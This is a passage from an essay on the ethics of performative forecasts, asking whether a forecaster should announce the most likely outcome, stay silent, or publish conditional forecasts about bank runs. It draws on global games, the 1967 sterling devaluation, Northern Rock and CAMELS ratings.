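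Other rules also satisfy orthogonality. One forecaster could toss a coin between the two accurate forecasts, and another could always announce the outcome that depositors prefer. The second forecaster would announce the bank's survival even if she had bet against it, because every depositor wants it to survive. Taken literally, orthogonality excludes only the forecaster's own preferences. Ortmann reads Khosrowi more strictly, as asking modellers to go by the evidence alone and leave judgements about outcomes to people with a democratic or other mandate. Only this stricter reading counts against announcing the best outcome when everyone agrees on what is best.

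The pandemic dispute also differs from the bank case in the temptation forecasters face. Winsberg was worried about exaggerated forecasts of doom, which mislead people about a policy's drawbacks and benefits. The bank's forecaster can be accurate whichever outcome she announces, so the complaint against her has to be that she decides something for other people while appearing only to report it.

### Whether a forecaster can ignore the effects

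Ortmann denies that carrying on as before is neutral, and he says that ignoring a forecast's effects is not neutral either. A forecaster with good reason to think that her forecast will cause a run could ignore this only by pretending not to know it. She would also mislead the public if she presented the run as unavoidable when it depended on what she said. He notes that even the doctor breaks the rule against wishful modelling, since she gives her warning partly because it may change the patient's habits. He says that anyone who puts accuracy ahead of consequences has made a value judgement that others may reasonably reject.

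Ortmann is right that choosing to announce the most likely outcome is a value judgement, but it may be a good one. We expect judges to apply the law regardless of which party they would like to win. That expectation rests on values, but each verdict need not express the judge's own. Similarly, when forecasters ignore the consequences of their forecasts, people can use those forecasts without first finding out what the forecasters want. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* describes the rival approach, which assesses predictions partly by how desirable their likely consequences are. A prediction chosen that way also expresses a view about what ought to happen, and readers who don't share the view may have trouble separating it from the evidence.

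A judge who sets her preferences aside can still follow the law, but a forecaster who does so needs the facts to determine an answer. Accuracy doesn't determine one when either of two forecasts would come true if announced. The duty to set preferences aside can guide her only if one outcome is the most likely in some sense that doesn't depend on which forecast she announces.

### Four meanings of "most likely"

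The most natural way to decide which outcome is most likely is to use the background chance of a run. If it is above one half, the forecaster announces a run, and otherwise she announces survival. This is close to what people normally mean by "most likely", and it also limits her influence on the outcome. Van Basshuysen proposes measuring a forecast's influence by how far it moves the outcome from what would otherwise have happened. With a background chance of 70%, announcing a run raises the chance of a run by 30 percentage points, while announcing survival lowers it by 70. A forecaster who has to announce one of them and wants to interfere as little as possible should therefore announce a run. But that lowers the depositors' average total by 20.4, whereas announcing survival would raise it by 47.6.

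The background chance is also hard to estimate, because a forecaster who always publishes never sees what would have happened without her forecasts. Van Basshuysen admits the difficulty and suggests statistical comparisons with similar cases, but a bank the forecaster has never discussed may differ from the banks she has written about.

She could instead announce whatever the audience already expects. Her forecast would then depend little on her own opinion and heavily on any rumour the depositors believed. When a false rumour reached Merton's Last National Bank, customers expected it to fail, so a forecaster following this rule would have lent the rumour her authority. Expectations also vary from person to person. Suppose that in the bank with 100 depositors, 40 of the 75 patient ones expect 80 withdrawals and the other 35 expect 25. The average expectation is about 54, just below the tipping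 point of 56.25, so the bank seems likely to survive. But the 40 pessimists will withdraw along with the 25 who need cash, making 65 withdrawals, and those who wait will get only 0.96 each.

Another way to define the most likely outcome is as the one that follows from the widest range of starting expectations. Depositors might expect any number of withdrawals from 25 to 100. The range above the tipping point is 43.75 wide out of 75, or about 58%, so by this measure a run is the most likely outcome. The figure is the same for a calm bank with a background chance of 5% as for a bank in trouble, because the width of the range measures how large a shift in expectations it would take to start or stop a run, not whether that shift will happen.

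The 58% also depends on the scale. If we describe expectations as a believed chance of a run, from 0 to 100%, anything above about 35% leads to a run, which is 65% of the range. We could instead describe them as the amount the bank could raise per person withdrawing if it sold everything. That amount is 4 if 25 people withdraw and 1 if 100 do, and a run follows if depositors expect less than 1.78. On this scale, only 26% of the range leads to a run, so survival becomes the most likely outcome. The bank is the same in each case, so a forecaster can't use the widest range to decide what to announce without a reason to prefer one scale.

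Finally, the forecaster could ask which outcome is most likely given her announcement. If everyone believes her, this is circular, because whichever outcome she announces will happen. If only some people believe her, one forecast may come true more easily than the other. Suppose those who disbelieve a forecast do the opposite. A forecast of survival then needs 44 of the 75 patient depositors to believe it, while a forecast of a run needs only 32 to make withdrawing the better choice. A forecaster who wanted only to be right would therefore lean towards predicting a run, but depositors couldn't learn from her prediction what would have happened to the bank without it.

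The readings give different answers in two situations that depositors cannot tell apart. In both, depositors are calm today and expect about 25 withdrawals, but in one of them only the forecaster knows that a gloomy newspaper story is probably coming.

| Meaning of "most likely" | Quiet week, background chance 5% | Gloomy story due, background chance 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Background chance | survival | run |
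| What the audience expects | survival | survival |
| Widest range, counted in withdrawals | run | run |
| Outcome given the announcement | either | either |

Defenders of announcing the most likely outcome should take "most likely" to mean the background chance, because only that reading accounts for both the calm depositors and the coming story. The reading would be better supported if economists could explain why one equilibrium rather than the other would occur without a forecast.

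### How private information can leave one equilibrium

The bank's two equilibria depend on the assumption that each depositor knows exactly what the assets will be worth, knows that the others know it, and so on. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) studied what they called global games, in which each player observes the payoffs with a small private error.

For example, a project of quality q might have two possible investors. If both invest, each gains q. If only one invests, that investor gains q − 1. Anyone who stays out gains nothing. Investing is always worthwhile if q is above 1 and never worthwhile if q is below 0. If both investors know that q is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one in which both invest and one in which both stay out.

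Now suppose each investor has only a private estimate of q, which may be slightly too high or too low. They can reason as follows.

1. An investor whose estimate is safely above 1 will invest, whatever the other does.
2. If her estimate is at the bottom of that range, the other investor's estimate is about as likely to be higher as lower. There is therefore at least an even chance that the other will invest, which makes investing worth about q − ½ or more. Since q is about 1, this is a clear gain, and she would still invest if her estimate were slightly lower.
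3. The other investor can work this out, so the argument applies again to somewhat lower estimates, and then to lower ones still. It stops at ½, where q − ½ is zero.
4. The same argument works upwards from 0. An investor with an estimate below 0 stays out. One with an estimate slightly above 0 has at least an even chance of investing alone, so she stays out too. This argument also stops at ½.

The only remaining pattern of behaviour is that people invest if their estimate is above ½ and stay out if it is below. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Global Games* give the same cut-off for a simple example. The result holds however small the errors in the estimates are, as long as neither investor can be sure what the other has seen.

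Van Damme and Carlsson proved that in games where two players have two options each, this kind of reasoning leads the players to the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink towards zero. Roughly, that is the equilibrium in which each player chooses what would be best if the other were equally likely to choose either option. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the idea to speculative attacks on currencies in 1998. Their model, in which traders observe the fundamentals with small errors, has only one equilibrium, while earlier models with exact information had several.

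If the theory fits a bank, "most likely" has a definite meaning, because the fundamentals determine what depositors will do without an announcement. A 70% background chance of a run means that the forecaster is 70% sure the fundamentals are too weak to prevent one.

We can roughly apply this calculation to the bank with 100 depositors. Suppose a patient, risk-neutral depositor thinks every number of withdrawals from 25 to 100 is equally likely. On average, waiting pays about 0.89 and withdrawing about 1.24, so the depositor withdraws and the theory predicts a run. Waiting would be as good only if the bank's assets grew to about 2.77 rather than 2. This test and the widest-range test can give different answers even when both count withdrawals. If the assets grew to 2.5, the bank would survive over slightly more than half the range, but withdrawing would still pay more on average because those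 who wait lose so much in a run.

The calculation uses the theory's rule of thumb in a case the 1993 proof doesn't cover. That proof is for two players, and a bank's payoffs are more complicated, because joining a run becomes less rewarding as the queue grows beyond what the bank can pay. The result is also hard to believe as a prediction, since nobody would deposit money in a bank that was bound to suffer a run. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner later extended the proof to games with any number of players and options. They still found a single equilibrium as the errors in players' private estimates vanished, but which one could depend on exactly how those errors were distributed. If depositors could withdraw part of their money, for example, a forecaster might need to know that distribution.

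### How a public forecast can restore several equilibria

The argument that led both investors to the same cut-off assumes that each thinks the other's estimate is about as likely to be above her own as below it. Public information can make this assumption false. Suppose both have heard a trusted public estimate that q is 0.7, and one has a private estimate of 0.4. She will suspect that her estimate is too low and that the other investor's is probably higher. The argument may then stop before it reaches a single cut-off, leaving more than one equilibrium.

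The public estimate can bring back several equilibria without being very accurate. Suppose it is 0.5, and all errors are normally distributed. If private estimates are typically off by 0.1, several equilibria return once the public estimate's typical error is below about 0.17. If private estimates are typically off by only 0.01, the public estimate's typical error must be below about 0.05, which is still five times the private error. The public estimate has this effect because each investor knows the other has heard it. In general, if a is 1 divided by the square of the public estimate's typical error, and b is the same for the private estimates, there is only one equilibrium, whatever the public estimate, as long as a²(a + b)/(b(a + 2b)) is no more than 2π.

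The effect can be large. If the public estimate is 0.5 and all the typical errors are 0.1, then in one equilibrium both invest unless their evidence suggests that q is about 0 or less, and in another both stay out unless it suggests that q is about 1 or more.

A believed forecast that a bank will survive can work in the same way. The reasoning that leads to a run starts with depositors whose information is so bad that they would withdraw whatever the others did. If everyone trusts the forecast, they conclude that hardly anyone is in that position, so the reasoning doesn't start. The announcement can therefore restore the forecaster's choice between outcomes, which private information had removed. Even when either forecast would come true if she announced it, the fundamentals may determine what would happen if she stayed silent. In that case, the theory supports using the background chance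 to define "most likely".

But a forecaster is rarely the only source of public information. *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2013) reviews work in which several equilibria return because of market prices, government policy, propaganda or what people learn over time. For example, a central bank that raises interest rates to defend its currency may hint at how weak it thinks the currency is. Traders then have to guess how other traders will interpret the move, and more than one guess may be self-fulfilling. In such cases, the fundamentals don't determine the outcome even if the forecaster says nothing. Her background chance then has to include a judgement about which way people will go, and the theory offers no rule for making it.

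Angeletos and Pavan show that an outside observer can make some predictions without knowing which equilibrium will occur. In their model of a government defending a currency or a regime, collapse is more likely in every equilibrium when fundamentals are weaker. The government intervenes only if its position is neither very strong nor very weak. If the same held for banks, a forecaster could say which of two banks was in more danger, but not whether a run on either was more likely than not. The weaker bank's depositors might well panic when they heard the forecast.

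### Turning 70% into certainty

Even if the forecaster knows the background chance exactly, the rule still makes a probable run certain. If she applied it to 100 banks, each with a 70% background chance of a run, all of them would fail, including about 30 that would have survived if she had said nothing. Nobody could identify those 30, because they would look just like the others.

The cost would be even greater if the forecaster treated the outcome that follows from the widest range of expectations as the most likely. With a background chance of 5%, the depositors in the 100-person bank would take home 164.6 on average if she said nothing, but 100 if she announced a run because 58% of possible expectations lead to one.

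A defender can point out that most banks are safe most of the time, and that the rule helps them. In a hypothetical country with 1,000 banks, 990 have a 2% chance of a run if the forecaster says nothing, and ten have a 70% chance, so about 27 fail without a forecast. If she announces the most likely outcome for each bank, all 990 survive because she has reassured their depositors, and only the ten fail. The rule may also explain why people believe her reassurances, since she doesn't reassure everyone.

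This is a good reason to prefer the rule to silence, but a weaker reason to prefer it to announcing the best outcome. To keep her reassurances informative, she has to withhold them from some banks, but she could choose only banks that she couldn't save because they have no good equilibrium. One example is a bank whose assets will grow too little to reward patient depositors. When she reassured people about a bank, she would then be telling them truthfully that it can survive if they leave their money in it. If they kept believing her, the ten endangered banks would also survive, provided each had a good equilibrium.

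Van Basshuysen has since moved partly away from the 2021 rule. In *Performative Power in Science*, he says that scientists should try to anticipate and avoid very harmful effects of what they publish. He doesn't hold them solely responsible for how much influence their work has, because that also depends on journals, universities, the press and politicians. This limit on their responsibility makes sense for epidemiologists who couldn't foresee how the public would react in 2020, but it hardly excuses a forecaster who knows that depositors will believe her and that her forecast will ruin a bank that had a 30% chance of surviving.

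The rule is most useful where the forecaster's judgement of the best outcome is unreliable, or where she has an interest in the result. But her wishes can also affect her estimate of the background chance. If the evidence supports a 55% chance of a run and her hopes lower her estimate to 45%, she will announce that the bank will survive. The bank will then survive, so checking the forecast against the outcome will not reveal that she broke the rule.

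## The case for staying silent

A forecaster whose announcement would decide whether a bank survives may feel that the decision isn't hers to make. Depositors haven't asked her to manage their affairs, and any forecast she announces would impose an outcome on them. Central bankers and finance ministers also influence what people expect, but they have a mandate to do so and must answer for the results. Ortmann uses the term "act appropriation" for the complaint that scientists who steer events without a mandate take over a responsibility that belongs to someone else. A forecaster who says nothing seems to leave that responsibility with whoever already held it.

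She may also be wrong about the bank. If depositors lost their savings because she mistakenly reassured them, most people would blame her more than if she had said nothing and they had lost just as much.

### Causing a run and failing to prevent one

That difference in blame depends on a distinction between doing harm and allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, think doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and almost all their opponents disagree.

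Philosophers also disagree about where to draw the line, but the main proposals give similar answers for a forecaster. In Philippa Foot's account, a person does harm by starting a harmful sequence of events or keeping one going, and allows harm by failing to stop a sequence that has other causes. Announcing a run on a calm bank starts the sequence, whereas keeping quiet while a rumour spreads only fails to stop it. Jonathan Bennett instead asked what would have happened if the person had behaved differently. If most of the other things she could have done would have avoided the harm, she did it. If most would have made no difference, she allowed it. Almost anything else a forecaster might say about a calm bank would leave it standing, so a forecast of a run counts as doing harm. Once a run is under way, almost anything she might say would leave it going, so her silence counts as allowing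 harm. (Bennett himself thought the distinction had no moral importance.)

If the distinction matters, it is a good reason not to announce a run, even when a run is the most likely outcome. It doesn't show that silence is better than reassurance, because a forecaster who saves a bank by truthfully announcing that it will survive harms nobody. To defend silence, she has to explain why it is permissible to let a run happen when she could prevent it with that announcement.

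James Rachels argued in 1975 that allowing harm can be just as bad as doing it. He imagined a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another who goes to do the same but finds the boy already drowning in the bath and watches. The second man seems no better than the first. Critics reply that both men wanted the boy dead, so the example may show only that their motives were equally bad. But people who think doing harm is worse than allowing it usually also accept that someone passing a shallow pond must pull out a drowning child, even if it ruins their clothes, as in Peter Singer's example. The distinction mainly limits how much we have to sacrifice to protect others, so it doesn't excuse a forecaster who stays silent when she could save a bank with one sentence and leave nobody worse off. Letting the run happen would be wrong, though causing one may be worse.

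In practice, reassurance may do harm, because the bank may be beyond saving. With a background chance of 70%, reassurance gains the 100 depositors 47.6 on average if the bank can survive. Suppose that if it can't, the people who trusted the reassurance lose 20. A forecaster who gives equal weight to harm she causes and harm she allows should speak if she thinks there is more than about a 30% chance that the bank can survive. If she counts harm she causes as twice as bad, she needs more than about 46%. The distinction between causing and allowing harm should make her more reluctant to speak, but it doesn't justify silence when she is confident that the bank can survive.

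The appeal to depositors' right to decide for themselves is also weaker than it looks. A depositor can decide whether to join a run but not whether one happens, so a forecaster who stays silent isn't deferring to anyone's choice. This argument for silence would be stronger before an election, where the result at least comes from people choosing between the candidates.

A forecaster's motive for staying silent also matters. Ortmann points out that an economist who expects a run might withhold the prediction to avert it. That may be a good thing to do, but it steers the outcome, so the economist can't also claim to have left the outcome to others.

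### How silence becomes a signal

The argument so far assumes that silence sends no message, but if people expect a forecaster to speak, they will try to work out why she hasn't. The philosopher Jeff McMahan holds that someone who withdraws protection that depended on her own continuing effort usually allows harm rather than doing it. A forecaster who reassures depositors every week and then stops might seem to fit that description, but her silence also gives them a new reason to withdraw their money. If depositors were calm until she stopped, then on Foot's account she has started the run.

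In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out what buyers can infer from silence when a seller knows a product's quality and can prove it at no cost. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay what they think the product is worth. If buyers assumed that silent sellers had products of average quality, 50, every seller with a better product would gain by proving its quality. The remaining silent sellers would then average 25, so those above 25 would speak up too. The average would then fall to 12.5, and so on, until only the sellers with the worst products had nothing to gain by speaking. Buyers who understand this assume that a silent seller's product is of the lowest quality.

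Depositors can reason about a forecaster in the same way as about someone selling a bank if they know that she speaks when the news is good. Suppose everyone knows that 20 of 100 banks are in danger, but not which ones. Depositors treat the chance that their bank is in danger as the chance of a run, and withdraw their money if it exceeds about 35%, the threshold for the bank described earlier. If the forecaster never comments, they put the chance at 20% and leave their money in.

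Now suppose she reassures the public about 80% of the safe banks, or 64 of them, and says nothing about the other 36, which are 16 safe banks and all 20 in danger. A depositor at one of these 36 now faces a 56% chance that the bank is in danger, and withdraws. The forecaster has said nothing false and nothing bad about any bank, yet she has started 36 runs, 16 of them on safe banks. The table shows how the result changes with the number of banks she reassures.

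| Safe banks reassured | Banks not mentioned | Share of these in danger | Runs caused by the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | none |
| 42 | 58 | 34.5% | none |
| 43 | 57 | 35.1% | 57 |
| 64 | 36 | 56% | 36 |
| 80 | 20 | 100% | 20 |

She can reassure 42 banks without harming the others, but a 43rd reassurance sets off runs on the remaining 57, 37 of which are safe. Further reassurances protect more of the safe banks. If she reassures all 80 safe banks, only the endangered ones suffer runs, but depositors can then read her silence about them as clearly as a forecast of failure.

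Depositors will read less into her silence if it may have an innocent explanation. Suppose they know she has examined only half of the banks, picked at random, and that she again reassures 80% of the safe ones she finds. She would reassure 32 banks and leave 68 unmentioned, of which 20, or 29%, are in danger. That is below the threshold, so nobody runs. A forecaster can therefore be less dangerous when her audience knows there is a lot she hasn't examined.

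Her silence carries no information only if she stays silent whatever she finds out. She has to adopt this rule before she learns anything about the banks, since depositors would notice if she adopted it during a panic. She also has to keep it when the news is good. If a false rumour spreads about a sound bank, like the one in Merton's parable, she has to let the bank fail even though she could easily save it. If she makes an exception, depositors at the next bank in trouble will notice that she hasn't made one for them.

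### The chancellor who would neither confirm nor deny

Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, James Callaghan, tried to rely on such a rule in November 1967, when the pound was fixed at $2.80 and under heavy pressure. According to Scott Newton's *The Sterling Devaluation of 1967* (2010), Callaghan and the prime minister, Harold Wilson, agreed on 8 November that the 18th would be the right date for a devaluation, but they kept looking for a loan large enough to avoid it. The US Treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, warned in his *Memorandum From Secretary of the Treasury Fowler to President Johnson* that the British were "at the end of the line" and might devalue within a week without substantial long-term credit.

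The BBC then reported that Britain would receive a loan of $1 billion. On Thursday 16 November, the Labour MP Robert Sheldon asked in Parliament for a statement about it. Callaghan replied that "it would clearly be wrong for the Government either to confirm or to deny" such a rumour, according to *Foreign Loan* in Hansard, the official record of debates. When MPs pressed him, he cited a long-standing practice that ministers are not expected to confirm or deny press statements. The opposition's Iain Macleod suggested that continued uncertainty was "the worst of all worlds". Callaghan agreed that the uncertainty was bad for the exchanges, but still declined to comment.

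According to Time's *Britain*, an article on the crisis, the pound had been recovering that day and plunged when Callaghan refused to answer. On Friday it slipped just below the government's support level, and holders sold in a panic. The Bank of England's *Commentary* (1968) describes selling "on a massive scale" once the market became convinced that devaluation was imminent. The government announced the devaluation at 9.30 on Saturday evening. The National Archives' *Pound devalued* gives the new rate as $2.40, a cut of 14.3%.

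Callaghan could hardly have given a better answer. The government had not secured the loan, so he could not truthfully confirm it, and if he had denied it, speculators would have learned that no rescue was coming. But the practice he appealed to could not make his silence neutral, because the authorities did announce good news. Two days earlier, they had announced a loan of about $250 million to help repay the International Monetary Fund. Traders could reasonably infer that a chancellor who had secured a loan four times as large would have announced it too.

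Callaghan's answer probably didn't decide whether Britain devalued, since the government agreed to do so that same day. His silence may have made the last two days before the devaluation more expensive, but the timing doesn't prove that he caused the selling. Representatives of the leading financial powers, then meeting in Paris, went home without publicly promising help, which could also have alarmed traders.

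The exact amount the government spent was secret at the time. *Time* reported estimates as high as half a billion dollars for the week. The Bank's dealing records later showed that it spent $728 million between the end of October and 16 November, before Friday's panic. For every $500 million the Bank spent on pounds at just above $2.78, it got pounds worth only about $431 million after the devaluation. The British public lost the difference, about $69 million, and the sellers avoided the same loss.

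Silence was also hard to enforce. *What's the Context?* (2017), written by government historians, says that devaluation was an unmentionable word even in Cabinet and that officials burned papers that referred to it. Newspapers in Britain, Europe and the United States printed rumours anyway. The Herald reported that in the 1990s another minister, William Waldegrave, argued that Callaghan's answer on devaluation might have misled anybody, although he thought it the right thing to say in such an extreme situation.

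### When someone else breaks the silence

A bank's use of emergency loans can reveal as much as a forecast. The US government set up the Reconstruction Finance Corporation in early 1932 to lend to troubled banks and other businesses, and at first it kept borrowers' names confidential. A law passed in July required the corporation to report new loans to Congress every month, and from August the House made the names public. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz wrote in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963) that depositors took a bank's appearance on the list as a sign of weakness. Runs often followed, and banks became afraid to borrow.

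Later studies broadly support them. James Butkiewicz concluded in 1995 that the loans helped to stabilise banks at first, but that publishing the borrowers' names made the loans less effective. So much else went wrong in American banking that winter that the effect of the lists is hard to isolate in nationwide figures. Sriya Anbil's *Managing Stigma During a Financial Crisis* (2018) makes a closer comparison, between borrowers whose names came out and borrowers whose names stayed secret, and finds that the exposed banks lost more deposits. Since both groups had borrowed, the loans alone can't explain the difference.

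The lists truthfully stated who had borrowed and made no predictions. They were alarming because strong banks had little reason to borrow, so being listed suggested that a bank was weak. In October 2008 the US Treasury tried to avoid this by having nine large banks accept government capital together, including some that said they didn't need it. Depositors could then learn little about any one of the nine from its having taken the money.

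In Britain, the secret came out at an even worse moment. On the evening of Thursday 13 September 2007, the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a large mortgage lender, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The authorities confirmed the report the next morning and described the bank as solvent, but long queues formed outside its branches. The run ended only after the government promised on Monday to guarantee the deposits. Until then, customers had good reason to queue, because deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000.

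In *The Run on the Rock* (January 2008), the House of Commons Treasury Committee began its account of the run with the BBC's report, but mainly criticised Northern Rock's directors for relying too heavily on short-term borrowing and the regulator for letting them. It also criticised the authorities for taking days to arrange the support and for failing to prepare the guarantee that eventually stopped the run. These criticisms seem fair. The broadcast may have determined when customers found out, but the authorities had always intended to announce the support, and an official announcement without a guarantee might have alarmed people just as much. Anyone who plans to keep quiet in a crisis needs to know what they will say if the news gets out.

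### Ratings that banks may not publish

Bank supervisors come closest to following the kind of rule that makes silence neutral. In the United States, they rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, a system known as CAMELS. The Federal Reserve and the other federal banking agencies treat the ratings as confidential, and a bank may not publish its own.

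The ban on banks disclosing their ratings is essential, because otherwise Grossman and Milgrom's argument would apply. Banks with a rating of 1 would advertise it, those with a 2 would follow so that nobody took them for a 3, and depositors would soon assume the worst of any bank that kept quiet. Something like this began to happen when some insurers asked banks for their ratings before insuring the banks' directors against lawsuits. In 2005 the agencies jointly reminded banks that they were not allowed to answer, so every bank has to give insurers the same reply, whatever its rating.

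In 2025 the Federal Reserve made it easier for large banks to count as "well managed", but the change did not make their ratings public. A bank's ratings can become public after it fails. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve published the bank's ratings the following month in a review of its own supervision. By then, publishing them could no longer cause a run on the bank, but it was also too late to help anyone decide whether to keep money there.

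Depositors have some information about their banks, because American banks have to publish their accounts every quarter. The Federal Reserve also publishes the results of its stress tests, which estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. These disclosures follow a timetable and cover weak and strong banks alike, so depositors can't infer anything about a particular bank from the decision to publish, though they may learn something from the contents. A fixed rule to publish can therefore keep silence from misleading people just as effectively as a fixed rule to say nothing.

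### Depositors who need a warning

The most serious objection to silence is that some banks really are insolvent, and their depositors need to know. Such a bank has no good equilibrium, so a forecaster who stays silent about it is letting people deposit their wages in a bank she knows can't repay them, rather than declining to choose between two possible futures. If she follows a rule of silence, she also has to defend adopting it.

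She can meet much of the objection by making one exception to the rule, for banks that would fail whatever depositors expected. Suppose that of the 20 banks in danger, five are insolvent and 15 are sound but vulnerable to a run. If she warns the public about the five and never comments on any other bank, 15 of the remaining 95 are in danger, or about 16%, which is less than the 20% that depositors feared before. Her silence is still a signal, but a mildly reassuring one that doesn't expose the vulnerable banks.

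This works only if she can tell an insolvent bank from a vulnerable one, which is difficult when the value of the bank's loans is uncertain. If she mistakenly warns depositors about a solvent bank, she will cause the run herself. So she should require much stronger evidence to issue a warning than to suspect a bank privately.

Even a correct public warning may not be the best way to help. Suppose a bank owes 1 to each of 100 depositors and has assets worth 60. If a forecaster announces that the bank is insolvent, the first 60 people in the queue will get all their money and the other 40 will get nothing, so the warning mainly benefits people who hear it early and live near a branch. If a supervisor closes the bank before the news gets out, each depositor can receive 0.60, or 0.50 if the bank loses another 10 before it closes. The forecaster should therefore take her evidence to the supervisor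 first, and consider a public warning if the supervisor fails to act while the bank continues to take deposits.

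## The case for publishing conditional forecasts

A forecaster who stays silent about a bank withholds information that depositors, managers and regulators could use. She could instead tell them what would follow from each course of action and let them choose. For example, she might say that the bank will survive if the government guarantees its deposits, without predicting whether the government will do so. A conditional forecast seems to avoid the complaints against the other answers, because she neither decides the bank's future for other people nor hides what she knows.

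### Forecasts and projections

Winsberg and Harvard's case against steering the public relies on distinguishing forecasts from projections. In Ortmann's summary, a forecast is a prediction of what will actually occur, and a projection is a prediction of what would occur under chosen conditions. Winsberg gives the example of a hospital that needs a forecast of how many intensive care beds it will need in a pandemic. A government comparing public health measures needs a projection for each one. In *Scientific Models and Decision Making*, Winsberg and Harvard similarly separate short-term weather predictions from projections of the climate under different levels of carbon dioxide emissions.

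Epidemiologists make a similar distinction. *Scenario Design for Infectious Disease Projections* explains that modellers usually give the probability of an outcome if certain conditions hold, but not the probability that they will hold. That omission makes projections attractive to a forecaster whose words could decide the outcome. The British government's pandemic modelling group similarly models epidemics without suggesting policies. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* records a workshop at which Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London described the group. Participants also discussed the problem that people often lump projections, worst cases and "central scenarios" together as "forecasts".

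Projections are also harder than forecasts to check against what happened, so *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* leaves them out. If a model projects that millions will die under one policy, the government will probably avoid that policy, and nobody will find out whether the projection was right.

Winsberg thinks we can sometimes get around this by looking at places that did roughly what the government avoided doing. Sweden and Florida took relatively mild measures, and he concludes from such cases that the Imperial College models were too pessimistic. The models' defenders can reply that the worst figures in Report 9 assumed no "spontaneous changes in individual behaviour", and people changed their behaviour everywhere. Winsberg accepts this, but finds it "extremely convenient".

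### When a conditional forecast has one right answer

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, work out when an announcement cannot affect the accuracy of a conditional forecast. Let F be the forecast, A the condition and Y the outcome. Suppose that the forecast can affect the outcome only by changing the condition, and that no hidden factor influences both the condition and the outcome. Then anyone who knows the value of A learns nothing more about Y from knowing what the forecaster announced. In symbols,

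P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where do(F) means that the forecaster announces F. The right-hand side does not contain F, so there is exactly one correct conditional forecast, which is P(Y | A).

They also prove a converse. If a forecaster knows only which quantities can affect which others, and the forecast can affect the outcome without going through the condition, she cannot be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists. There may be one, but she would need to know more about the situation to tell.

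Their example is an epidemic in which the government introduces social distancing if the announced chance of many cases is above 50%, and otherwise does nothing. Distancing always keeps cases low, and without it cases are always high. If the forecaster announces 80%, the government acts and there are few cases, but if she announces 20%, it does nothing and there are many. No figure she announces can be accurate, because the true chance is 0% if she announces anything above 50% and 100% if she doesn't.

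Suppose a forecaster announces that there will be many cases without social distancing and few with it. Her forecast is correct if the government chooses distancing and few cases follow, and it would be just as correct if the government ignored her and many cases followed.

Once people distance, only half of this forecast can be checked, because nobody sees what would have happened without distancing. Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish a forecast that is right about the conditions that might actually arise from one that is also right about the conditions that won't. A forecaster could exaggerate the danger of doing nothing without ever being found out, and some ways of rewarding accuracy would even reward her for exaggerating.

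### Conditions that no depositor controls

The epidemic has no accurate unconditional forecast and the bank with 100 depositors has two, but a conditional forecast can be correct in both cases. For the bank, the forecaster can announce that if more than 56 people withdraw, waiting pays less than withdrawing. This is true however depositors respond, because it follows from the bank's contract and the value of its assets. The theorem applies, with the number of withdrawals as the condition and the payoff from waiting as the outcome.

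But the government in the epidemic can read the forecast and then decide whether to introduce distancing, while no depositor can decide how many others will withdraw. The forecast about the bank leaves both equilibria possible, and the depositors know no more than before about which one will occur.

The forecaster could choose a condition that each depositor does control, and announce, "If you wait, you will get 1.81." If everyone believes her, the patient depositors wait and the forecast comes true. But "If you wait, you will get nothing" would also come true, because everyone who believed it would withdraw, so she still has to choose between two accurate forecasts. What a depositor gets by waiting depends on the other depositors, who have heard the same forecast. The forecast can therefore change what a depositor would get by waiting without changing whether that depositor waits.

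| Conditional forecast | Who can bring the condition about | Would a different forecast have been just as accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| "If 57 people withdraw, waiting will pay 1.26" | no single depositor | no |
| "If you wait, you will get 1.81" | each depositor | yes |
| "If the bank stops paying after 25 withdrawals, waiting will pay 1.81" | the bank | no |

The forecast in the last row is the most useful, because the bank's managers can act on it and it has only one right answer. A forecaster who wants to leave the choice to others should therefore look for someone who can change the depositors' incentives. If the forecaster tells the depositors about the tipping point instead, they have a choice they can make only together.

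A conditional forecast may still do some good. Suppose a patient depositor thinks there is a 25% chance that the bank is insolvent, and a 20% chance of a run if it is sound. If insolvency would cost him as much as a run, he puts the chance that waiting is a mistake at 40%. This is above his threshold of about 35%, so he withdraws. Now suppose a trusted forecaster first announces that waiting pays more as long as no more than 56 people withdraw. The depositor learns that the bank is sound, lowers his estimate to 20%, and leaves his money in. The forecast has prevented a run by correcting his view of the fundamentals. It would not have helped if he had never doubted the bank and had put the chance of a run at 40% because he distrusted the other depositors.

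Conditional forecasts could also help countries that wrongly think climate change is a tragedy of the commons. A projection of what each country would gain if they all cut emissions could show them that a better equilibrium exists, though they would still have to trust one another to reach it.

### How a warning can lower the threshold

Ortmann raises the further difficulty that publicity can make an accurate conditional forecast wrong. An economist might truthfully say that a run will follow if 10% of a bank's customers withdraw their money. If economists keep repeating this in public, customers may become so anxious that 5% is enough.

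Suppose each of a bank's 100 depositors starts with a 5% fear of a run and becomes three percentage points more fearful with every unexpected withdrawal. After ten withdrawals, their fear reaches 35% and they withdraw their money too. If constant discussion of bank runs raises the starting fear to 20%, they do so after only five.

A cautious forecaster should prefer claims about what waiting pays, such as the tipping point of 56, to claims about when people panic, such as Ortmann's threshold, because anxiety can't change how the bank's contract calculates payments. But the figure of 56 assumes that the bank can sell its assets early at their full price of 1. If the buyers also hear the warning and offer only 0.9, the tipping point falls to 46. Boeken and colleagues also acknowledge that it may be hard in practice to justify assuming that a forecast works only through the named condition.

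### Forecasts for governments and forecasts for crowds

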